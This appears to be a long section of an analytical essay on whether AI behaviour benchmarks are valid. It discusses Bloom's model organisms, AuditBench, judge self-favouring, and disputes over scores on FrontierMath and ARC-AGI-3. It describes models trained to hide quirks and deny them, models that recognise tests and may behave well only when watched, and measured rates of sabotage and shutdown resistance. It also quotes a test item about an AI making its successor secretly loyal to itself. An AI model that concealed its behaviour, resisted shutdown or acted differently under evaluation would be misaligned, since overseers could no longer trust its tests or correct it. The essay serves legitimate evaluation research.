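Strictly, though, the researchers changed the system prompt, and the prompt could raise the score without producing the behaviour they intended. Bloom's design makes this hard to rule out, because the same text told each organism how to behave and seeded the test. If a description of "emotional bond" actually described ordinary warmth, the organism would act warmly, Bloom would test for warmth, and the scores would separate the two versions very well. Serapio-García and colleagues' personality prompts had the same weakness, because they were matched to the questionnaire's own subscales.

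The gap between the animal-welfare organism's scores and the baseline's may have the wrong cause. Bloom's "meta-judge", a model that summarises each set of conversations, described this organism as morally inconsistent, easy to manipulate and liable to enable serious harm to animals. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who later trained models to show many of the same behaviours, define this one in *AuditBench* as caring strongly about animals and withholding information from users who might hurt them. If Bloom's organism had similar instructions, some of its high scores may reflect nearly the opposite of what the researchers intended. Automatic summaries can be wrong, so someone would have to read the conversations to check.

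### Large gaps and small ones

A system prompt that tells a model to defend the dignity of objects produces a behaviour that is hard to miss. Released models usually differ by much less. To see how much this matters, let p₁ and p₂ be the elicitation rates of two models, each tested on n conversations. The standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With 50 conversations per model, the difference between rates of 70% and 0% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the gap is nearly 11 standard errors. The difference between 14% and 10% has the same standard error, but that gap is only about 0.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Three repetitions, or 150 conversations per model, would raise the gap to only about 1.1 standard errors. A researcher would need about 1,030 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true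 difference between 14% and 10%.

The experiment therefore shows that Bloom can detect strong behaviours, but it is much weaker evidence that Bloom can rank two ordinary models with similar rates. It also doesn't calibrate the scale, since a rate of 30% on scenarios written to provoke a behaviour is little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

Organisms of several strengths would make a harder test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses five system prompts to turn one Claude model into five responders whose correct ranking is known in advance. One always declines to engage and refers the user to a professional. A scoring method unrelated to the construct would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking all five correctly, compared with 1 in 2 for a pair.

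Trained organisms can come in finer steps. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, average the weights of an organism with those of the model it came from:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

Merging with q = 0 gives the original model, and q = 1 gives the full organism. They use merging to make organisms more realistic, but a benchmark developer could also use it to make a series of models with gradually stronger behaviour. A score that rose steadily along the series would be better evidence than one large gap. The developer would have to confirm that the behaviour itself rose steadily, since it may not change in proportion to q.

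### Why self-promotion did not separate

With example conversations in the seed, the self-promotion organism scored about 8 points lower than the baseline. Across 150 conversations each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so the prompt can't have raised the rate by much. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the baseline did promote itself about as often as the organism, so there was no difference to detect.

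They may be right, but a badly designed test could produce the same transcripts. If the simulated users keep asking whether the model is better than a human expert, almost any model will say something flattering about itself, and a careful reader will find self-promotion in both sets of conversations. Reading the replies would not reveal that the scenarios were at fault. The meta-judge's summaries give some reason to suspect this, since they describe both versions as promoting themselves when a user prompts them to, and one mentions direct comparisons with human alternatives.

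The simplest independent check would be to give Sonnet a system prompt telling it to be modest. If the rate of self-promotion fell from 65% to near zero, the test would be responding to the model's tendency to self-promote, and that tendency would be strong in the baseline. If the rate stayed around 60%, the scenarios would probably be producing the behaviour in any model. People could also look for self-promotion in ordinary conversations not generated by Bloom, without knowing which version of the model they were reading.

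Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to promote itself, and an automated test similar to Bloom found more self-promotion in every trained version than in the original. Automated tests can therefore detect self-promotion when the baseline leaves room for an increase. This makes the explanation for Bloom's result more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the test and the model were both different.

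### The missing ten-by-ten grid

In all ten comparisons, Gupta and colleagues score an organism on the test for its own behaviour and compare its score with a baseline model's. This known-groups evidence can't show that the flattery test measures flattery in particular, because a test that scored any strange behaviour highly would also separate nine or ten organisms from their baselines.

To find out, the researchers would need to score every organism on every test. Let r_ij be the elicitation rate of organism i on the test for behaviour j, and b_j the baseline's rate on that test. Each cell of the grid holds the difference

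d_ij = r_ij − b_j.

The published experiment covers the ten cells on the diagonal, where i = j. Neither the report nor its appendix gives the other 90. By Campbell and Fiske's logic, each diagonal value should be clearly higher than the other values in its column. Here is an invented grid for three of the behaviours, in percentage points above the baseline:

| Organism | Flattery test | Emotional-bond test | Deference test |
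|---|---|---|---|
| Built to flatter | **45** | 38 | 5 |
| Built to encourage attachment | 40 | **42** | 8 |
| Built to defer | 30 | 10 | **44** |

Judged by the diagonal alone, all three tests work about equally well. The whole grid shows that the deference test is specific, but the flattery and emotional bond tests barely separate the organisms built to show those two behaviors. A developer with these results could report that a model shows strong people-pleasing behavior, but should not publish separate rankings for flattery and emotional bonding.

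An organism may have acquired more than one behaviour, so a high value off the diagonal isn't always caused by a flaw in the test. A model told to encourage attachment will probably flatter people too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary-looking training data can also produce behaviours with no apparent connection to its subject. People would therefore need to read some of the conversations behind each surprising cell.

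The full grid would take another 4,500 conversations, or 13,500 with three repetitions, compared with 6,000 in the original experiment. A smaller test would have the judge score each existing conversation for all ten behaviours. Bloom's judge can already score additional qualities, such as how realistic a scenario is. This test would show whether the judge confuses one behaviour with another, but not whether the flattery scenarios also provoke other behaviours.

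Even the full grid would use only one method. If Bloom's evaluation and the organism's behaviour reflected the same misinterpretation of a description, scores would still be high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, so the grid would not reveal the mistake. A developer would also need a second method, such as scenarios written by people who had seen only a general definition of the behaviour.

### A different model running the conversations

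Gupta and colleagues also checked how much the separation depends on which model plays the user. For each of three behaviours, they had Claude Opus 4.1 write one set of scenarios and had four different models run the same scenarios. Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations.

On increasing pep, the average scores of the organism and the baseline differed by only about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when the other models did. The organism had the same instructions each time, so the smaller gap was a method effect. If GPT-5 had been the only model available, the researchers might have concluded that the test had failed or that the organism didn't work.

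The Bloom paper doesn't explain why GPT-5 did so badly here. The behaviour is becoming more excitable over several turns, so drawing it out may take a talkative user who gives the model something to be excited about. The paper does report that GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical settings, while Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation.

A low elicitation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless a model built to show the behaviour has been tested in the same way. If a released model scores 2% on increasing pep with GPT-5 running the conversations, it may lack the behaviour, or GPT-5 may have failed to bring it out.

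Opus 4.1 gave the widest separation overall, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. But a developer who uses organisms to choose a model for the test can't also use them as independent evidence that the test works. The separation will look a little wider than it should, because the developer chose the model that maximised it. The developer would need to confirm the result on behaviours that weren't used to make the choice.

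### GPT-5.2 told to be misaligned

Researchers can also use prompted systems to check a multiple-choice test. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly. The paper measures this with 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

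To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2 with different system prompts. Depending on the prompt, it chose the misaligned answer either 99% of the time or less than 1%. This is good evidence that the answer key is accurate. If the key were wrong on 10% of the questions, a model with a sound understanding of alignment could not have come so close to both 0% and 100%.

The gap is much weaker evidence about behaviour. A pupil told to fail a multiple-choice exam can score zero only by knowing the right answers. Similarly, the gap shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise the misaligned answers, but the model might act differently with real tools and a real opportunity to misbehave. As a second check, Tice and colleagues used models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on other tasks. This test is more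 demanding because nobody instructed those models to choose bad answers.

A few questions have debatable answers even though the gap is nearly perfect. In one, a user asks a model whether hidden instructions are influencing its replies, and the model has been instructed not to reveal them. The answer key marks concealing them as misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose to conceal them, and many companies that deploy chatbots would probably agree with that choice.

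In the main experiment, Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly making up about 1% of the training text. They based these documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503, which provides a useful check for coaching.

| Documents added | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
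|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour raised the score only on the questions they matched, which looks more like coaching than a general change. The documents about good behaviour lowered it on both sets of questions, so their effect went beyond the particular scenarios. But the same model wrote both sets in the same format, so the result doesn't show that the effect would carry over to a different kind of test.

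### AuditBench and behaviour built in by training

A system prompt is a crude way to make a model misbehave, since real faults usually come from training. AuditBench offers a more realistic set of models built to misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, nine of which share their names with behaviours in Bloom's experiment. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained each copy further, by one of two methods, to make it less likely to admit to the behaviour when asked. These combinations give four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

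AuditBench tests methods of *auditing*, in which an investigator looks for a problem without knowing what it is. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without extra tools, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

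The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on demonstrations and had the more effective training against confessions. A developer who validated an auditing tool only on the easiest models would badly overestimate how well it works on the hardest. Some tools that helped the agent on the easier models made it do worse on the harder ones.

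The type of behaviour mattered too. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appear in nearly every reply, so the agent could find them through ordinary conversation. It usually missed behaviours that depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which it could not notice if it never mentioned Anthropic.

Bloom has an easier task because the researcher names the behaviour in advance, so these success rates don't predict how well it would do. But the trained organisms would make a good test of Bloom. A developer could run Bloom on them for the nine shared behaviours and compare the gaps with those from system prompts. If the flattery gap stayed large but the gap for positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers disappeared, Bloom's original result would have depended on the method used to induce the behaviour.

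Models trained to misbehave can also differ from the baseline by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned their first set of transcripts, they found that in about a fifth of them the model continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. All but 5 of these 2,240 cases came from models trained with one of the two methods for discouraging confessions. A mistake in the training data had caused the problem, so they corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed it, a test that reacted to any odd behaviour could have separated those models from the baseline without detecting their hidden behaviours.

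### The same behaviour from different training recipes

AuditBench leaves open whether some organisms were harder to audit simply because they showed the behaviour less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to rule out that explanation. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the reference model's.

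They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. One of their methods was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its accuracy varied widely between recipes. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms, but only 16.3% of the time in "student" organisms, which had learned the quirk by imitating another organism's replies. No ranking of the recipes held for every quirk and every method.

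This is a serious problem for anyone who validates such a method on organisms from a single recipe. It is less serious for a behavioural test like Bloom, which scores how often the behaviour appears, and Szablewski and colleagues deliberately held that frequency roughly constant.

The same researchers also made organisms with system prompts. Even after the prompts were revised, these organisms showed their quirks in up to 12.5% of replies where the quirk didn't belong, compared with an average of 0.14% and a maximum of 1.0% for the trained organisms. All ten of Bloom's organisms used system prompts. If they also showed their quirks in the wrong situations, Bloom could have detected a behaviour without creating the right situation for it, and it might miss a trained model that misbehaves only in that situation.

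Szablewski and colleagues also made a small version of the missing grid by applying the scoring for each quirk to models that had a different one, which gave them a measure of background noise. With the oracle, quirks almost never showed up in the wrong models. With the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into likely words, scores for the right quirk were often no higher than the background level. Without this comparison, some of those scores would have looked like weak detections.

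Two organisms that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared two cake-baking organisms that both showed the quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself. Across 19 organisms from the collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.90, but it is probably too narrow because the organisms share one base model and only three quirks.

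An LLM judge might also react to such damage and give a rambling organism a high score for behaviour it doesn't have. Comparison with an untouched baseline can't rule this out because the baseline has no damage. A better comparison is an organism trained with the same recipe to show a different behaviour, since any damage common to both would cancel out in the difference between their scores.

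## Benchmarks validated on their developer's own systems

Anthropic built Bloom, wrote the prompts that turned Claude into model organisms, and supplied the judge that scored them. Many developers validate their benchmarks this way, and the evidence can be circular. For example, a developer might define "harm avoidance", build a system to fit that definition, test it on a benchmark that uses the same definition, and take the high score as proof that the benchmark works. The score would show that the developer applied the definition consistently, but not that the definition is good, because a mistake in it would affect the system and the benchmark in the same way.

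The problem gets worse when the developer also uses the score to promote a product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads the models the company tested on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark of professional work. That may well be true, but if OpenAI then defended GDPval v2 by noting that its most capable model ranks first, its claims about the model and the benchmark would depend on each other.

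### Five ways the evidence can mislead

In the invented example, the company's engineered safe system scored 93 on its harm-avoidance benchmark, while ordinary models averaged 61. The staff may have shaped the items around the system, perhaps without noticing. If they know that it handles chemistry questions well and medical questions badly, they may write more items about chemistry. To test for this, the company could ask people who have never seen the system to write new items using only the definition of harm avoidance, then check whether the 32-point gap remains.

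The engineers may also have tuned the system on the items, fixing each failure and running the test again. Testing it on items that the company withheld from them before the work began would show whether this inflated the score. If the system scores 70 on those items and the ordinary models still average 61, only 9 points of its 32-point lead carry over to new requests. Withheld items written by the same people can't reveal a bad definition, though, because they are based on the same definition.

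A judge from the same model family may like the system's style of reply. The company can test for this by having a judge from another family score the same replies. With E for the engineered system's average and B for the ordinary models' average,

judge effect = (E − B, company's judge) − (E − B, outside judge).

If the outside judge gives averages of 84 and 63, the gap is 21 points, and the judge effect is 32 − 21, or 11 points. The outside judge may have its own biases, so people should also grade a sample.

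A comparison can mislead if the developer chose the other systems because they were likely to score poorly. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, give the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them at 100% and 0%. They object to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for a similar reason. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. A developer can guard against this by choosing the comparison models with a published rule, before seeing any scores, and by including strong models that weren't used to select the questions.

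Finally, the developer may omit unfavourable results. If a company tries ten versions of a benchmark that can't detect anything, the chance that at least one shows a significant gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Developers can also test several models and report only the best results. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. A plan published in advance and a complete log of runs would expose both practices.

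### Claude as Bloom's judge

Anthropic released Bloom with a comparison of 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when asked to judge neutrally. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged them. The evidence for trusting it as a judge comes from 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Gupta and colleagues labelled these by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 models. Anthropic published the rank correlations, including these six:

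| Judge | Correlation with the hand labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The 95% intervals, by Fisher's method, are 0.74 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.18 to 0.68 for GPT-5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Claude may not be the better judge in general. Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judge's instructions after reading transcripts it had scored badly, and they say Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the revisions addressed those models' failures. GPT-5 might have done better with instructions revised to address its own mistakes. It was also less consistent, often giving different scores to the same transcript, which would lower its correlation even without bias.

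Gupta and colleagues labelled the transcripts only after they had finished revising the judge, so they could not have tuned it on those labels. They also examined the few cases where Opus 4.1 and the human labels strongly disagreed, and found no systematic error. However, they chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, so the figure might be lower on ordinary conversations, where most scores are similar.

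The Claude judges also agree with one another more than the human labels can explain. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 correlate at 0.85. If the labels were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.64, the product of their correlations with the labels (0.856 × 0.747). Holding the labels constant leaves a partial correlation of about 0.62. Part of this could come from errors in the labels, because two accurate judges would agree with each other where the human was wrong. The rest could come from Claude models reading transcripts in a similar way. Labels from several people outside Anthropic, working only from the definitions, would help separate these explanations.

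Even if accurate, a correlation of 0.86 with human labels would not rule out favouritism towards Claude models. Suppose a judge scores every transcript accurately but takes one point off the misbehaviour score whenever the model under test is a Claude. The correlation would hardly change. But Bloom's main result counts only scores of 7 or more, so it would miss every Claude transcript that deserved a 7. The right check is whether the judge's score minus the human score is lower, on average, for Claude transcripts than for the others. Forty transcripts are too few to measure this precisely. If half came from Claude models and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.9 points.

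Validation on the developer's own systems matters here because Claude models misbehaved least overall in the published comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0% on delusions and sabotage, 10% on self-preservation and 43% on self-preference. Most GPT models had rates between 9% and 52% on delusions, and DeepSeek V3 had rates between 70% and 91% across the four behaviours.

The detailed results suggest that Opus 4.1 did not consistently favour Claude models as a judge. It gave itself a self-preservation rate of 85%, nearly as bad as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87%. It gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview a slightly better rate on that test (7%) than Opus 4.5, and it gave Kimi K2 Thinking only 2% on delusions. A smaller bias is still possible, especially on self-preference, where Gupta and colleagues had to tell the judge which model it was scoring.

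Test recognition may also explain the low rates of some Claude models. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 were the only models that repeatedly indicated that they knew they were being tested. The three Claude models also had rates near zero on delusions and sabotage. They may behave well in general or only when they recognise a test. Recognition doesn't guarantee a good score, since Grok 4's rates ranged from 43% to 70%. A different judge reading the same transcripts could not determine whether the Claude models would behave as well if they didn't recognise the test.

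Gupta and colleagues also found that Bloom ranked four Claude models on self-preference in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation, which would happen by chance one time in 24. However, they had given Bloom example conversations modelled on the earlier evaluation, so the match is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The ranking also changed when the researchers varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the other three models changed places.

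The published comparison therefore supports the claim that Bloom's scores resemble the scores its developers would give. It gives weaker support to the claim that Claude models misbehave less than their competitors. Having GPT and Gemini models judge the existing transcripts would be an easy improvement. A fuller test would also have them write the scenarios and run the conversations, because a developer's model can influence a score at those stages too.

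### How much models favour themselves

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have measured the effects of writing a test and judging it separately. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation test. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little online text: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated them into English, and the model that had written the test judged the translations. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, from 1 for the best translation to 3 for the worst, and calculated

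self-bias = average rank a model gives itself − average rank the other two models give it.

A negative self-bias means that a model ranks better on tests it wrote than on tests the other models wrote. Claude Opus 4 had an average rank of 1.12 on its own tests and 1.67 on the others' tests, a self-bias of −0.55. To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers also replaced the judge with a separate translation-scoring program.

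| Model | Self-bias when it writes the test | Self-bias when it writes and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Every model came first on its own tests, though at most one of them can be the best translator. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test texts and the bias from judging the translations compound. Claude's results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-4.1's are less clear, because its self-bias when it judged translations of texts written by people was −0.44, larger than when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

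The researchers think a model writing in a language it handles poorly falls back on a few patterns. About 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts got stuck in repetition, and a model translates its own odd texts better than other models do. Between the least varied and most varied quarters of each model's texts, the bias from writing the test shrank from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude.

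In English, where models write more varied text, the bias mostly disappeared. On open-ended chat prompts it was −0.02 for Gemini and 0.01 for Claude. GPT-4.1's bias was −0.21 in English and almost the same in Bemba, an exception that the paper's summary of "near-zero" bias omits. Bloom's conversations are mostly like the English case, so Claude's result in English is mildly reassuring. But those judges were rating the quality of answers, and a model could be fair about quality and still be lenient about misconduct.

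Chen and Liu (2026) found no significant self-favouring in *SemVerBench*, which tests whether models can tell if a version of a piece of software satisfies a stated requirement. In one of the systems it covers, for example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1", because that expression means 2.0.0 or later. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 of the 240 questions, and the other 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and kept a question only if two independently written programs agreed on the answer.

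In this design, each answer is "true" or "false" and ordinary code determines which is correct, so there is no judge model that could reward its own style. Self-favouring could enter only through the choice of questions, but the comparison was too small to rule that out. GPT-4.1 scored 84.4% on questions from its own family and 74.4% on those from the other two, a 10-point advantage with a 95% interval of about −2 to 22 points. The study would reliably detect only an advantage of about 18 points or more.

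A simpler possible explanation for the whole pattern is that Gemini's questions were harder for every model. All five Claude and GPT models did better on their own family's questions, while Gemini did 14 points worse on its own. Harder Gemini questions would produce this result by lowering the five models' scores on "other" questions and Gemini's score on its "own" questions. The comparison therefore can't separate self-favouring from difficulty. Chen and Liu could separate them by checking whether GPT models beat Claude and Gemini models by more on GPT's questions than on the rest. Ranking the models within each test, as Xu and colleagues did, also separates them.

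Together, the two studies suggest that developers should score against fixed answers wherever the construct allows it. But nobody can write a program to check whether a reply encourages a delusion, so benchmarks like Bloom will still need judges.

### FrontierMath and its funder

A developer can also influence a benchmark that someone else builds. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and used it in December 2024 to promote its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

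Branford and Kraft overstate the problem when they argue that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Hard mathematics problems cost money to write, so somebody has to fund them, and Branford and Kraft give no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers of the o3 announcement could not allow for a conflict of interest that they didn't know about, and they could not check a verbal promise. The natural safeguard would be for the benchmark's builder to keep a set of problems that the funder never sees, run the test itself, and publish the scores on both the hidden problems and the ones the funder can see. If a model did much better on the problems its developer could have seen, outsiders would have a reason to suspect tuning.

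OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The work on open problems is better evidence that the model is good at mathematics. Nobody could have put the solutions to those problems in the training data, so the funding of FrontierMath doesn't affect this evidence.

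### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. It scores higher if it needs fewer moves. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

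*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, explains the two setups using results from the previous model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. That difference of about 37 points is much larger than the newer model's gain over its predecessor in the standard setup, which was less than 8 points.

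OpenAI had campaigned for the change. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing mathematical problems. Its official score was 7.8%, which The Decoder attributes to the loss of the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for everyone's official scores so that comparisons are fair.

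OpenAI has a good argument. The two settings contain no information about the games, so using them doesn't tune the system on the test items, and OpenAI's customers can use them too. Human players can remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that erases a model's reasoning partly measures how well the model takes notes. The standard setup provides weak evidence of this, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%).

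The 100% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games when it keeps its reasoning, but poor evidence that it beats its rivals, which might also improve with adapted setups. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that its own setup raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a score near 100% hardly distinguishes between strong models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra when both models use that setup.

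Both scores measure a model together with its memory, settings and surrounding software. The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is more informative for customers who will use OpenAI's own tools. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening summary of its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the setup.

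OpenAI also announced that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Including those nine would close the gap only if Fable scored about 75 points higher on them than on the rest, so the missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. Comparing the two models on the 113 tasks they share would still be a cleaner test.

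### A safety gate tuned on its own test

The web page of *AI Governance Benchmark*, a small project, gives an unusually frank account of tuning a system on the benchmark's items. The developer provides no evidence beyond the page, so the details here are self-reported. The project tests language models on topics such as privacy and compliance. It also tests a larger system that the developer built around a model. That system includes a "gate" that blocks harmful requests before the model sees them.

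The developer reported that the gate improved scores by 34.84 points, the largest figure the project had published. In a retraction dated 29 July 2026, the developer wrote that the gate had "overfitted to its own battery" of test items and that fixing this removed the benefit. In the new run, the gate acted on 6 items instead of 31. Four were plainly harmful requests that the underlying model already refused without the gate. The other two were false alarms, including a request to analyze how gambling companies target people who relapse.

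The comparison with the underlying model was essential, because blocking four harmful requests out of four doesn't show how many the model would have refused without the gate. The developer still reports a gain of 6.63 points for the whole system across 193 items, with an interval from 1.05 to 12.21, and says that the analysis was written before the run. That is better evidence than the retracted figure, but the system's main component is a model tuned for governance questions, and the developer also built the governance benchmark. Only questions written by someone else would show whether the gain extends beyond that benchmark.

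### The case for letting developers do it

Developers often have good reasons to validate a benchmark on their own systems. Outsiders can train some closed models to misbehave through developers' paid fine-tuning services, but only within the developers' limits and without access to the weights. Training a model to misbehave also takes money and detailed knowledge of how it fails. Anthropic's researchers ran the Bloom experiment, and others can discuss this weakness only because the researchers disclosed information about the judge's instructions.

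It also matters what the developer stands to gain. A company that reports a safety score of 93 for its own product makes its benchmark appear to work and also advertises the product. A team that builds a deliberately flattering model has only the test to promote. It may still overrate the test, but it has less reason to do so.

Companies may also know more than their published benchmarks show. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on simulated attacks, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. One participant valued safety benchmarks as a way to hold companies accountable independently of their own model development. Another thought companies often published them as part of a "PR campaign". Five interviews are too few to show how common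 either view is.

### Outside systems, sealed predictions and outside review

The most direct remedy is for outsiders to supply the engineered systems. A developer could give another team the definition of a behaviour, and that team could build five systems that have it and five that don't, then return all ten without labels. If the benchmark's scores were unrelated to the behaviour, it would have only a 1 in 252 chance of ranking the right five highest. If building the systems requires access to a closed model's weights, the company can provide it while the outside team decides what to build and keeps the labels.

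As the earlier cases illustrate, held-out items address tuning, and judges from several model families address favouritism. Wohnig and colleagues propose something like a supervised exam. Questions stay secret until the test, every model runs in the same sealed environment, and the organisers replace some of the questions each round. Before the test, the organisers publish a *hash* of the questions and answers, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. Outsiders can later check a sample against the code. The hash protects against tampering, but secrecy gives a lot of power to whoever selects the questions, so Wohnig and colleagues want a community of reviewers to select them.

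A developer can use a hash in the same way to prove that a prediction was made before the results. The prediction should be specific enough to fail, such as "the flattery organism will score at least 30 points above the baseline on the flattery test, and less than 10 points above it on the deference test". Dated records can also show that a requirement was set after the results. The Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark, or *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), sets ten requirements that a model provider must meet before testing. Its signed records show that the full list dates from 13 August 2026. Stenstrom and colleagues had already run two providers in July that failed it, so they describe those two failures as findings made in hindsight.

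Stenstrom and colleagues' disclosures are a good model in other respects. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They report that the company built the 128 tasks against its own systems, paid the $245.99 that the runs cost, and gave no vendor a chance to reply before publication. They had also used up their reserve of unseen tasks, so they can't confirm their finding that four of the benchmark's seven parts are saturated. No Iterate product appears in the ranking, but they say this does not remove the bias, because those products had already influenced the tasks.

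They also designed a safeguard against selective reporting. When a model's response fails for technical reasons, the software that controls retries cannot access the correct answer or the score, so nobody can retry only the cases that would help a favoured model. If failed responses had been left out of the scores, a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would have ranked first.

Readers can't measure the bias that a disclosure warns them about, because the tasks are private. Stenstrom and colleagues accept this objection and suggest applying their procedure to someone else's public tasks. For benchmarks used in regulation, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends keeping live questions private but publishing the procedures, the validity tests, and the qualifications and pay of the people who wrote the hardest items. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026),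 from a neighbouring field, treats transparency and the separation of roles as two different requirements. That seems right, since a company can disclose everything and still be evaluating its own systems.

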